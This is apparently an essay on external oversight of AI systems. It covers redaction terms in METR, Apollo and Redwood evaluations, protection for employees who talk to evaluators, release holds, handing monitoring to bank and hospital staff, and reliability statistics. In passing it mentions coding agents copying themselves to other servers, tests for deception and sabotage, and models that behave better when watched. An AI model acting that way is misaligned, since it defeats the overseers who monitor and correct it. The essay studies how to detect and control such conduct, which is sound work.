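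The companies' replies and the leaked account can both be true, because a company doesn't need to approve a text if it can remove anything confidential from it. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The contract's definition of "confidential" therefore matters more than any promise of editorial independence.

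The terms have varied a good deal from one project to the next:

| Work | What the company could remove | What the outsiders could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | Non-public information | Where OpenAI had removed something important to their conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI | Sensitive information | Nothing on their own authority |
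| METR's November report on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Companies can grant this right easily, and it is valuable because readers who know that the evidence for a conclusion is missing can give the conclusion less weight or ask the company why. But METR found at Anthropic that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret.

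Rules about redactions don't cover what evaluators choose to leave out themselves. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. Their worry is reasonable, because a harsh report might do more harm than good if it led developers to keep out every later investigator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

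One remedy is for the team to file its complete draft with a public body before the company comments on it. The bank's regulator could receive the draft, and perhaps AISI could for a frontier developer in Britain. The body would keep the draft secret, but it could compare the draft with the published report and tell the public if the company had removed anything other than its secrets.

### What employees tell the team

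OpenAI's attestation rule requires Apollo to get either OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before it publishes what an OpenAI employee says. The rule has a decent purpose, because employees can be mistaken and their casual remarks are not the company's position.

An engineer might tell Apollo that one of the monitors was switched off for two weeks in September. If Apollo can see the monitoring records for September, it can check the claim and then publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. The request reveals that somebody talked, and if only four people knew about the monitor, it comes close to revealing who. OpenAI can also decline, and although Apollo may report the refusal, readers probably won't learn what the engineer said.

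Engineers at OpenAI have a recent reason to worry about talking to outside evaluators, because the company fired the safety researcher Tomek Korbak and two colleagues in October. Korbak said he was fired for his contact with METR, while OpenAI cited breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can have a real policy on sensitive information and enforce it most strictly against people who talk to evaluators.

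A written list of permitted topics would help honest employees, but it would not protect someone who makes a mistake or whose manager wants revenge. Protected contact between employees and the evaluators would require a channel that the company can't read, such as the team's own phone numbers, and a rule protecting employees who share too much in good faith. The evaluators have already signed a confidentiality agreement, so if an engineer tells them a trade secret, the company can ask them to keep it out of the report rather than fire the engineer.

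Dismissals are harder to regulate, because a company must be able to fire someone who sells secrets to a rival. An independent reviewer, perhaps a retired judge, could examine the case of any employee the company wants to fire within a year of their contact with the evaluators. The employee would stay on full pay during the review, without access to sensitive systems. Some employees who expect to lose their jobs for other reasons might contact the evaluators just to get this protection, but that would cost the company only a few weeks of extra salary. The evaluators should also have the right to publish how many of their contacts have lost their jobs. More than 200 researchers have signed the open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, whose demands include protection from retaliation.

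### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example of what is lost through redaction. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and did so separately from METR's embedded team. They interviewed about 15 employees, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

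METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. One input was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. According to Lorica, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models.

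METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees gave much more dramatic figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Publishing the poll without METR's comments would have misled many readers, so published evidence still needs an explanation of how to interpret it.

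METR's full report had about 100 pages before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Readers can still see the broad conclusions and many benchmark scores, but they can't check one of the most important findings, that METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's view of them changed several times during the assessment. METR concedes that the published report is less open about its evidence than Cotra had called for six weeks earlier.

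Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

His second reason is serious, especially for this subject. Cotra's case for openness is strongest for evidence about safeguards, such as how Anthropic catches a misbehaving agent, because publishing it could make rivals safer. It is weakest for evidence about what drives the acceleration, which could help rivals train models faster. But Anthropic itself decided what to remove, and both of its reasons favoured removing material, so nobody outside can tell how much it removed for safety and how much for profit. An independent reader of the full 100 pages could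 tell.

METR corrected the public record despite the redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public claim in August that the speed-up was still below a factor of two with the private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

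In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could make this correction because Anthropic, to its credit, had shown it both the public and private versions of the report. Every external team should get the private version of any safety report its client publishes, and should have the right to say where the public version gives a more favourable impression.

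### Who can delay a training run or a release

METR published its review about three and a half months after the date of the models it discussed. If it had reached the same view in July, it could have told Anthropic and perhaps the public, but it seems to have had no power to make Anthropic wait. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to let outsiders delay a training run or a release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that the usual sequence is testing, fixing and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model.

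Both companies have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027 and had introduced a 14-day interval before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. An external team could test the model during that interval if Anthropic handed it over on the first day, but the team would have only ten working days, half the time given as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Code of Practice. A company that sets its own interval can also shorten it when a rival gets ahead.

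The case against giving outsiders a veto is fairly good. Evaluators lose nothing from a delay, so they may ask for too many, and a company that fears an open-ended veto won't invite them. A short, limited hold would avoid most of these problems. The team's lead could delay a release once, for up to two weeks, if she gave written reasons. The board could overrule her, but it would have to disclose publicly that it had.

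If releasing a month earlier is worth $100 million, a two-week hold costs about $50 million. The hold is worth it if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $10 billion. Evaluators can't estimate such chances precisely, but a lead who has just found that the monitors miss a dangerous behaviour could reasonably think the chance is higher than 1 in 200.

A hold on a training run needs more care, because dangerous behaviour may appear mid-run and an agent can do damage before its training is finished, as the July break-in showed. The lead should be able to cut off the agents' access to the internet and other tools immediately, but the board should decide whether to continue training. A hold is simpler at the bank, where the lead can require a clerk to approve every refund until the agent stops splitting them, though customers will wait a day longer for their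 money.

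## How an operator learns to monitor its own system

The external team's lead can require a clerk's approval for every refund only while the team has a contract. In the long run, the bank's own staff have to notice that the agent is splitting refunds, work out why and stop it.

### What the team has to pass on

The bank needs the tests, the monitoring software, descriptions of the threats, good judgement about flagged cases, practice in handling incidents, and people with the authority to stop the agent.

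A threat description explains one way the system could fail, what might cause it and what traces it would leave. For the double refunds, the traces are a timeout followed by two payments to one account. The description should also identify failures that leave no trace in the log, such as the agent politely rejecting a valid complaint.

The tests and software are easy to copy but harder to keep working. If the monitor runs on the external team's servers under a licence that ends with the contract, the bank loses it when the team leaves. Before the team leaves, at least one of the bank's engineers should have changed a rule in the monitor and deployed the new version without help.

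Judgement is much harder to write down. Once somebody notices that a few double refunds are correct, they can write a rule for them, but the next exception will be different.

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) show how much written criteria can cover. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, working on written criteria for judging an AI system that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into entries in the medical record. They produced criteria for 823 cases, but had trouble with treatment plans and patients' emotions. One reviewer said the criteria tended to be too generic for some situations. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the system, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

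The bank's staff therefore have to learn part of the work by judging cases alongside people who are good at it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals hold meetings modelled on those in which doctors review cases that ended badly. Hospital staff would discuss harms and near misses that involved AI, including cases where the AI's part is plausible but uncertain. The bank could discuss five difficult refunds a month in the same way. Its reviewers should commit to a decision before the outside expert gives hers, or they will mostly learn to agree with her.

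Incident drills reveal problems that people miss when they read the plan. For example, the plan may name the right person to call at 23:00 on a Friday but list the phone number of someone who has left.

The authority to stop the agent comes from the bank's board, so the external team can't hand it over. The board should name someone on every shift who can switch the agent off without asking the department that runs it, and should promise not to punish anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. At least one drill should end with that person actually switching the agent off for a few minutes.

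### Four stages

A handover can go through four stages, each with a test for entering it and a test for leaving it. The numbers here are illustrative and would suit the bank:

| Stage | Entry test | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders do the work, the operator watches | The bank has named four reviewers and freed half of their time | Each reviewer explains 20 past cases correctly and runs the main tests alone |
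| 2. Both do the work | Both groups can open the same sessions without seeing each other's decisions | On 200 new cases, the bank's reviewers find at least 90 percent of the serious ones |
| 3. The operator does the work, outsiders watch | Every shift includes someone who can stop the agent | Staff catch at least 54 of 60 planted cases, and stop the agent within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill |
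| 4. Outsiders check samples | The outsiders can still draw samples from the full log themselves | For six months, the samples contain no serious failure that the staff missed |

The bank's team learns most of the external team's judgement in the second stage, when both groups read the same sessions and have to explain to each other why they disagree. The bank will want to shorten this stage because it is paying for both readings.

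The third stage is hard for the external team, which has to keep quiet while a reviewer clears a bad case. At the bank, the team can wait until the end of the shift to point out the mistake, because the bank can usually reclaim a wrong refund. If a coding agent may be copying itself to another server, the team must speak up at once, so the staff learning to monitor that agent should practise on planted cases in an isolated copy of the system.

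The pass mark of 54 out of 60 separates good staff from mediocre staff fairly well. Staff who catch 80 percent of such cases on average have about a 3 percent chance of passing, while those who catch 95 percent have about a 97 percent chance.

In the fourth stage, the outsiders should sample unflagged sessions as well as flagged ones. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for AI that clears X-rays without a radiologist. Once radiologists stop reading those images, ordinary audits can no longer compare their reports with the AI's, so radiologists could read a random selection of the images the AI called normal.

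An operator can be at different stages for different risks. The bank's staff may be ready for the fourth stage on double refunds while still watching the outsiders investigate split refunds. They may also have to go back a stage when the bank adopts a new model, because its failures may look different from the ones they learned to recognise. Whether the outsiders should eventually leave depends on more than the staff's skill.

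### Planted cases and time to detection

Reviewers who recognise a planted case will probably take more care over it than over a real one, so their catch rate on planted cases will overstate how well they do on real ones. Shah and colleagues asked clinicians to guess whether each case came from a real visit or an AI model. The clinicians recognised 86 percent of the artificial cases, from clues such as unnaturally polished language, speakers who never interrupted each other, and drugs that don't exist.

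But the clinicians also called 37 percent of the real cases artificial, so only about 30 percent of the cases they called artificial really were. They had been asked to guess which cases were artificial, which a busy reviewer may not think about. Even so, the team should build each planted case by changing one detail of a real session, such as the account that receives the refund. Afterwards it can ask the reviewers which cases they thought were planted. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate is unreliable.

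The team should also measure detection time, counted from when the failure happens until someone limits the damage, because an alert has no effect if nobody reads it. Suppose the team plants ten cases. Staff deal with eight within five hours. The ninth happens on a Friday night and takes 60 hours, and nobody finds the tenth. The median is five hours or less, but most of the harm would come from the last two cases. The team should therefore report the slowest detection and the number of missed cases along with the median.

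### When high agreement hides missed cases

Planted cases cover only the failures that the team can imagine, so the two groups should also compare their decisions on real sessions. Suppose both read the same 200 sessions:

| | Outsiders flag | Outsiders clear |
|---|---|---|
| Operator flags | 30 | 10 |
| Operator clears | 10 | 150 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 sessions, or 90 percent. That sounds better than it is, because most sessions are harmless and the groups would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

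kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Each group flags 40 sessions, or 20 percent. If each chose its 20 percent at random, the groups would agree on 68 percent of the sessions, with 4 percent flagged by both and 64 percent cleared by both. Kappa is therefore (0.90 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68), or about 0.69. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement.

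The operator nevertheless missed a quarter of the sessions that the outsiders flagged (10 of 40). With so few flagged sessions, the true share could plausibly be from 14 to 40 percent. Kappa can also improve while the misses stay the same. If both groups read another 1,800 harmless sessions and clear them all, agreement rises to 99 percent and kappa to 0.74, but the operator has still missed a quarter of the flagged sessions. The exit test should therefore use the share of serious cases that the operator finds, with kappa as supporting information.

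Because the outsiders can also be wrong, a third reviewer should judge the 20 disagreements without knowing which team flagged which session. Suppose the reviewer finds that 8 of the 10 sessions flagged only by the outsiders were serious, as were 3 of the 10 flagged only by the operator. If all 30 sessions flagged by both teams were serious, there were 41 serious sessions, of which the operator found 33 (80 percent) and the outsiders 38 (93 percent). The operator is not ready to leave the second stage, but it found three serious sessions that the outsiders missed, which gives them a reason to learn from the bank's staff.

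Both groups may also have missed some of the same sessions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both have missed about one session (8 × 3 / 30). The mistakes probably aren't independent, because the outsiders taught the operator's staff what to look for. As the training succeeds, the two groups will agree more often, including when both are wrong. Some of the planted cases should therefore come from people who took no part in the training.

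### What a developer needs to learn

A developer already has engineers, the model and its training records, and its staff may understand the monitoring software better than the outsiders do. But the staff probably have less practice at attacking that software, as METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic suggests. In the second stage, the developer's engineers and the outsiders could attack the same monitor separately and then compare the flaws they found.

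Shared tools make such comparisons easier. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, a free set of tests for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and similar behaviour. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations for the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. AISI made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research. AISI's own free framework, Inspect, handles the routine work of writing and running evaluations.

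If the external team writes its tests in tools like these, the developer can rerun them on new models. An outsider can later run the same tests to check the results, which is difficult if each side uses its own software. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with the model's real instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. This lets the developer test its own setup instead of a generic one, and should make the tests harder for a model to recognise.

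Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. No developer now controls Petri, but a developer running it in-house still decides which situations to test and which results to publish. The developer could also train a model on any test situations that are public, so the external team should keep some secret even after teaching the developer everything else. Petri and Inspect are evaluation tools, so the developer still needs software to monitor real sessions.

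### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Hospitals are usually much further from running their own monitoring. In a national sample cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1 percent of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not continuously check for changes in the data. A chief medical informatics officer quoted in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything".

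The radiology department of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has one of the best-documented programmes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department uses 17 algorithms it developed itself for tasks such as outlining organs on scans. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. The department began systematic monitoring in spring 2024.

In the programme Cook and colleagues describe, IT staff receive automatic alerts every day about crashes and heavy memory use. The team that built the algorithms checks usage, failures and changes in the data every week. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for their views. Radiologists formally accept, reject or send back the results of four algorithms, and imaging specialists correct the outlines that some other algorithms produce. Cook and colleagues don't say how many people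 fill these roles, but their paper has 24 authors from radiology, IT and digital health, so a small hospital probably couldn't copy the whole programme.

One of the simplest checks, a weekly count of how often each algorithm ran, revealed two silent failures. In one, someone had changed the description of a series of scans, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical systems had cut off a prostate algorithm, which the clinic then retired because it already had an alternative.

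In the yearly review, staff found out why an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing. Each crash had looked unique when they investigated it, but when they put a year's cases together, they saw that the crashes came from the large images and thin slices that a new kind of scanner often produced. Without the algorithm, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. The clinic stopped sending those images to the algorithm while the team developed a new model.

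These results are useful, but they mostly concern algorithms that stopped working. A run count can't reveal an algorithm that outlines the wrong part of an organ every time. The team usually learns of such errors only if someone reports them. The clinic also had engineers who could change the algorithms, because it had built them itself. Most hospitals that buy AI don't have such engineers.

### Smaller hospitals and clinics

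The Health AI Partnership, a group led from Duke University, tries to build these skills at sites with far fewer resources. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which hospitals and firms with AI experience help four community health centres and one community hospital. The paper recommends that each site have a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who champions the tool and a senior executive who provides the money. Some of these people can come from outside the site. A site that learns enough can later teach others, and by then it probably no longer depends on the organisations that taught it.

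The partnership has commissioned an independent evaluation, but Gulamali and colleagues had no results to report. They point to an earlier federal programme that helped medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89 percent of participants had adopted them at least in part, compared with 58 percent of other practices. But the participants may already have been keener to adopt them, and installing a records system is easier than monitoring an AI model.

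North Country HealthCare, a group of 13 rural clinics in Arizona, shows how hard the work can be. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the group had a year of support through a partnership, including monthly office hours with the Mayo Clinic and a mentor from Kaiser Permanente. While the group was preparing to try an AI note-taker at one site, its clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily, and its chief information officer and compliance director both left. Jennifer Cortes, the physician who leads the effort, was grateful that the partnership could review some of the group's work in their absence.

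Advice to such organisations differs on how much expertise they need. The Center for Care Innovations relays the view that most don't need a dedicated AI team and should train their existing IT, compliance and legal staff. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement considers data science expertise essential, whether it comes from employees, a university or consultants. Both are probably right about different tasks. A trained IT employee can count runs, collect complaints and switch the system off, but the organisation needs a statistician to judge whether a rise from three to six missed brain haemorrhages a month is more than chance.

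Small hospitals should therefore keep the simple checks and the authority to stop the system, and share the specialists. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the abilities that a model uses in many tasks, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. Hospitals that use the same model could then pool their findings without sharing patient data, if they keep logs in a standard form. If a model starts leaving drug allergies out of summaries, one hospital may see two cases and attribute them to chance, but fifty hospitals pooling their findings would see a hundred.

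### How nuclear plants learned from one another

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room operators' response was a major reason the accident was so severe, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Before the accident, the nuclear engineer Forrest Remick had doubted that the examinations for reactor operators fully covered what mattered for safe operation.

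The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews plants on site, accredits their training and circulates reports on incidents. It has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, as Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The loans probably spread skills in both directions. Place worked at four plants before he became an INPO evaluator, and was later loaned to a power company as a vice president.

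When INPO's reviewers find a serious enough gap, they document it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant to close it. INPO also monitors plants continuously, placing each in one of four categories. Just under 70 percent are in the category with the least INPO involvement, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. This target is risky because reviewers can also meet it by becoming more lenient.

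In March 1985, the nuclear regulator, the NRC, endorsed the industry's own accreditation of training, run by INPO, but kept its responsibility for evaluating that training. During a two-year trial, it could compare accredited and unaccredited programmes using inspection reports and the results of licensing examinations, which the NRC's *Task HF2* lists among its criteria. The NRC then concluded that INPO's programme was effective, according to *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*, an account by the plant owner Entergy.

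Formal training rules followed in 1993. In *Nuclear Worker Training*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, calls the process slow and bumpy but says it made plants safer. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review, because the regulator changed its rules over the same years.

Nuclear reactor operators also keep training throughout their careers, typically for one week in five, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*. A bank or hospital won't train its reviewers that much, but a reviewer who hasn't seen a serious case for eight months also needs practice, and planted cases can provide it.

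Utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. Some safeguards limit their influence. For example, three of the five people who decide on each plant's accreditation must come from outside the nuclear utilities. An AI version of INPO would need similar outsiders and the backing of a regulator.

Peer review would suit hospitals better than frontier developers. Two hospitals that use the same scan-reading model have little to hide from each other, whereas OpenAI would be reluctant to show Anthropic's engineers its training records. Even INPO has to negotiate confidentiality agreements with some developers of new reactors, who want to protect their designs.

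### Why handovers fail

If every planted case in training is a double or split refund, the bank's reviewers will become very good at spotting those but may not learn to spot other failures. The team should keep at least one kind of failure, such as refunds to the wrong card, out of training and use it only in the final test. Reviewers who catch 95 percent of the familiar failures but 40 percent of the new kind have mostly memorised examples.

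An operator can come to depend permanently on an external monitoring team, especially if the team is pleasant and quick to answer. The team can track how often the operator's staff ask it to decide a case, and gradually stop giving answers. A consultancy paid by the month has little reason to hurry this. If it earned a bonus when the staff passed a test, it would gain from making the test easy, so someone else should set it.

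People who have learned the work will leave, as they did in Arizona. If each of four trained reviewers has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the bank has a 59 percent chance of losing at least one and an 18 percent chance of losing two or more. It should therefore train one or two more people than it needs. Each newcomer should review cases in parallel with an experienced colleague before working alone, and should pass the same test as everyone else, even if the external team left long ago.

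The external team may lose some of its independence by teaching. After a year of training the bank's reviewers, it will find it awkward to report that they are bad at the job, because the report would also reflect on its teaching. Goodfire has a similar conflict in its work at OpenAI. The team that trained the staff can still run the first three stages, but a different organisation should write the final test and check the samples in the fourth stage.

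## When an operator can run without outsiders present

The bank's reviewers could pass every handover test and still not be ready to work alone. They might find a serious failure and keep quiet about it, or the bank might replace the model a month later and make their training out of date.

### Competence, candour and stability

Before the external team leaves the site, the operator should show that it finds and fixes serious problems (*competence*), that it reports them even when this loses it money or embarrasses it (*candour*), and that neither the system nor the organisation changes without anyone noticing (*stability*).

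| | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Staff catch most planted cases, and failures they have fixed don't come back | Customers or outsiders find a serious failure first |
| Candour | The operator reports failures that make it look bad, including some the outsiders already knew about | The operator's own files contain a serious failure that it never reported |
| Stability | For a year, every change on the servers matches a notice the operator sent beforehand | Outsiders discover a new model, permission or monitor that nobody mentioned |

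The handover tests measure competence fairly well. Candour is harder to test, because an operator that hides its failures and one that has none both report no failures. The team can test candour with failures it already knows about. Suppose it finds 20 minor wrong refunds in its own sample and waits two weeks before mentioning them. The bank reports 14. Four of the other six don't appear in the bank's case files, so the staff missed them. The last two have case files, but nobody told the team. Those two should worry the team more than the four, because better training won't fix them. The team should never delay mentioning a failure that could seriously hurt someone.

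An operator can also be candid with the outsiders but less so with the public, as Anthropic was with its August risk report.

Stability covers staffing and budget as well as software. If the bank halves its monitoring budget or loses two of its four trained reviewers, tests passed in the spring are weak evidence of how well it will monitor the system in the autumn.

Strength in one of these areas doesn't make up for weakness in another. If an operator isn't candid, for example, greater competence makes it better at hiding its failures.

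### What a clean record proves

An operator that wants the outsiders to leave will usually point to its record. By the formula for finding rare failures, the chance of *n* sessions without a serious event is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, so this 95 percent upper bound is approximately

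3/*n*

After 3,000 clean sessions, the bank can therefore claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, but not a rate of zero.

The bank must also allow for events that nobody noticed. If its staff and monitors would notice only a share *s* of serious events, the bound rises to

3/(*n* · *s*)

To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with *s* = 0.6, the bank needs 3/(0.00001 × 0.6), or 500,000 clean sessions. The bank can estimate *s* from planted cases, but that estimate is uncertain too. If staff caught 36 of 60 planted cases, the true share could plausibly be as low as 0.47, in which case the bank would need about 630,000 clean sessions. For failures that leave no trace in any record, *s* is zero and no number of clean sessions is enough.

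The time this takes depends on how much work the system handles each day. The bank's agent handles 50,000 tasks a day and would need only ten days, but the bank should wait longer because ten days may not include a month's end or a software update. A hospital model that reads 200 scans a day would need almost seven years.

A developer that wants to show its coding agents cause less than one disaster per century needs 300 years without a detected disaster, even if it would notice every one. If it would notice only 60% of them (*s* = 0.6), it needs 500 years. Running ten times as many sessions doesn't shorten this, because the acceptable rate per session then falls by a factor of ten.

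One noticed event doesn't make the record worthless. It raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the bank would need roughly 790,000 sessions instead of 500,000. But the bank will presumably fix whatever caused the event, and the record will then describe the system as it was before the fix.

The formula also assumes independent sessions. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Agents' failures often cluster, so the bank should treat 3/(*n* · *s*) as the strongest claim it can make.

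The detail in the log matters as well as its length. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next move or intervenes. In their example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A coarse log would record only that there were four failures, so an assessor couldn't tell whether all four were missed dangers. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A hospital's log should likewise separate the scans its model moved up the queue unnecessarily from the haemorrhages it left waiting.

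The paper raises another problem that applies to withdrawing outsiders. If a car brakes and doesn't crash, this doesn't show that braking was necessary, because nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, a year without incidents while outsiders are on site doesn't show whether they prevented incidents or were unnecessary.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as the civil airliner limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

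They asked what an assessor should expect after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the program, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the assessor would first have to observe a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years.

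An assessor can get by with less testing by starting from a strong belief that the program is reliable, but then most of the assessor's confidence comes from that belief. A good track record doesn't justify much of that confidence. If a developer's last *n* products all met the standard and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This calculation is probably too favourable to AI developers, since it assumes that the products are alike, and each new model is supposed to do things the last one couldn't.

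Finding and fixing failures also gets slower, because frequent faults tend to show up early and the rare ones remain. In data from one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures rose from 22 times that average to 70 times as the program improved. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

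Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if we built very reliable software, we wouldn't know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software being that reliable. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by never letting a plant's safety case assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the plant needed.

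An operator that wants the outside monitors to leave sooner should consider giving its agent fewer powers, because it then has less to prove about the agent's behaviour. If a clerk must approve refunds above 1,000 dollars, a bank needs much less proof of how its agent handles large refunds. If a coding agent can't reach the open internet, its operator needs less proof that it would never copy itself there, provided that someone keeps testing the barrier.

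### When a model update resets the count

New model weights should reset the count to zero. The bank may be confident that the new model is better, but this confidence doesn't carry over the old record as well as one might expect. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much it can support. Suppose the old system is known to fail with probability *p*, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the highest failure probability the assessor should expect is

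1 - (1 - *p*) · *c*

With *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *c* = 95 percent, this comes to about 1 in 20. The old system's excellent record hardly affects the answer, because the assessor doesn't know how bad the new system would be in the remaining 5 percent of cases. This worst case is harsh, and an assessor who can rule out a disastrous update may claim a better figure. But Littlewood and colleagues found that even an assessor who is certain the new system is better will be too optimistic if they start from the old system's estimated reliability and then add failure-free tests of the new one.

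Other changes call for a partial reset:

- A new tool, permission or set of instructions resets the count for every failure it could plausibly affect. If nobody can say which failures those are, it resets the whole count.
- A repair also resets it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to gain confidence in one seems to be a long run without a failure from it.
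- A new group of users resets it too, because reliability in one setting doesn't predict reliability in another. A refund agent with a clean record on card payments has no record on mortgages.
- A new monitor changes *s* without changing the agent. The old sessions still count, but with the old value of *s*.

If the hospital replaces its model every four months, each version reads only about 24,000 scans. With *s* = 0.6, even a clean record can show only that the rate is below about 1 in 4,800. The hospital could run each new version on half a million stored scans before using it, which would reveal many ordinary mistakes. This works less well for agents, because a stored customer complaint doesn't include the customer's replies to different questions the new version might ask.

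### Good conduct under observation

If someone was watching throughout, even a long record with a stable system shows only how the system behaves when watched. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The cars had good test results for years, but American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

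An AI model and the company running it may both behave better while someone is watching. Observing more sessions doesn't resolve this, because those sessions don't show how either behaves unobserved.

Unannounced checks help most with things that take a long time to arrange. A bank can tidy its desks in an hour but can't invent six months of case files that quickly. These checks reveal less about models, which have no information about who is in the building but may detect an unusual complaint.

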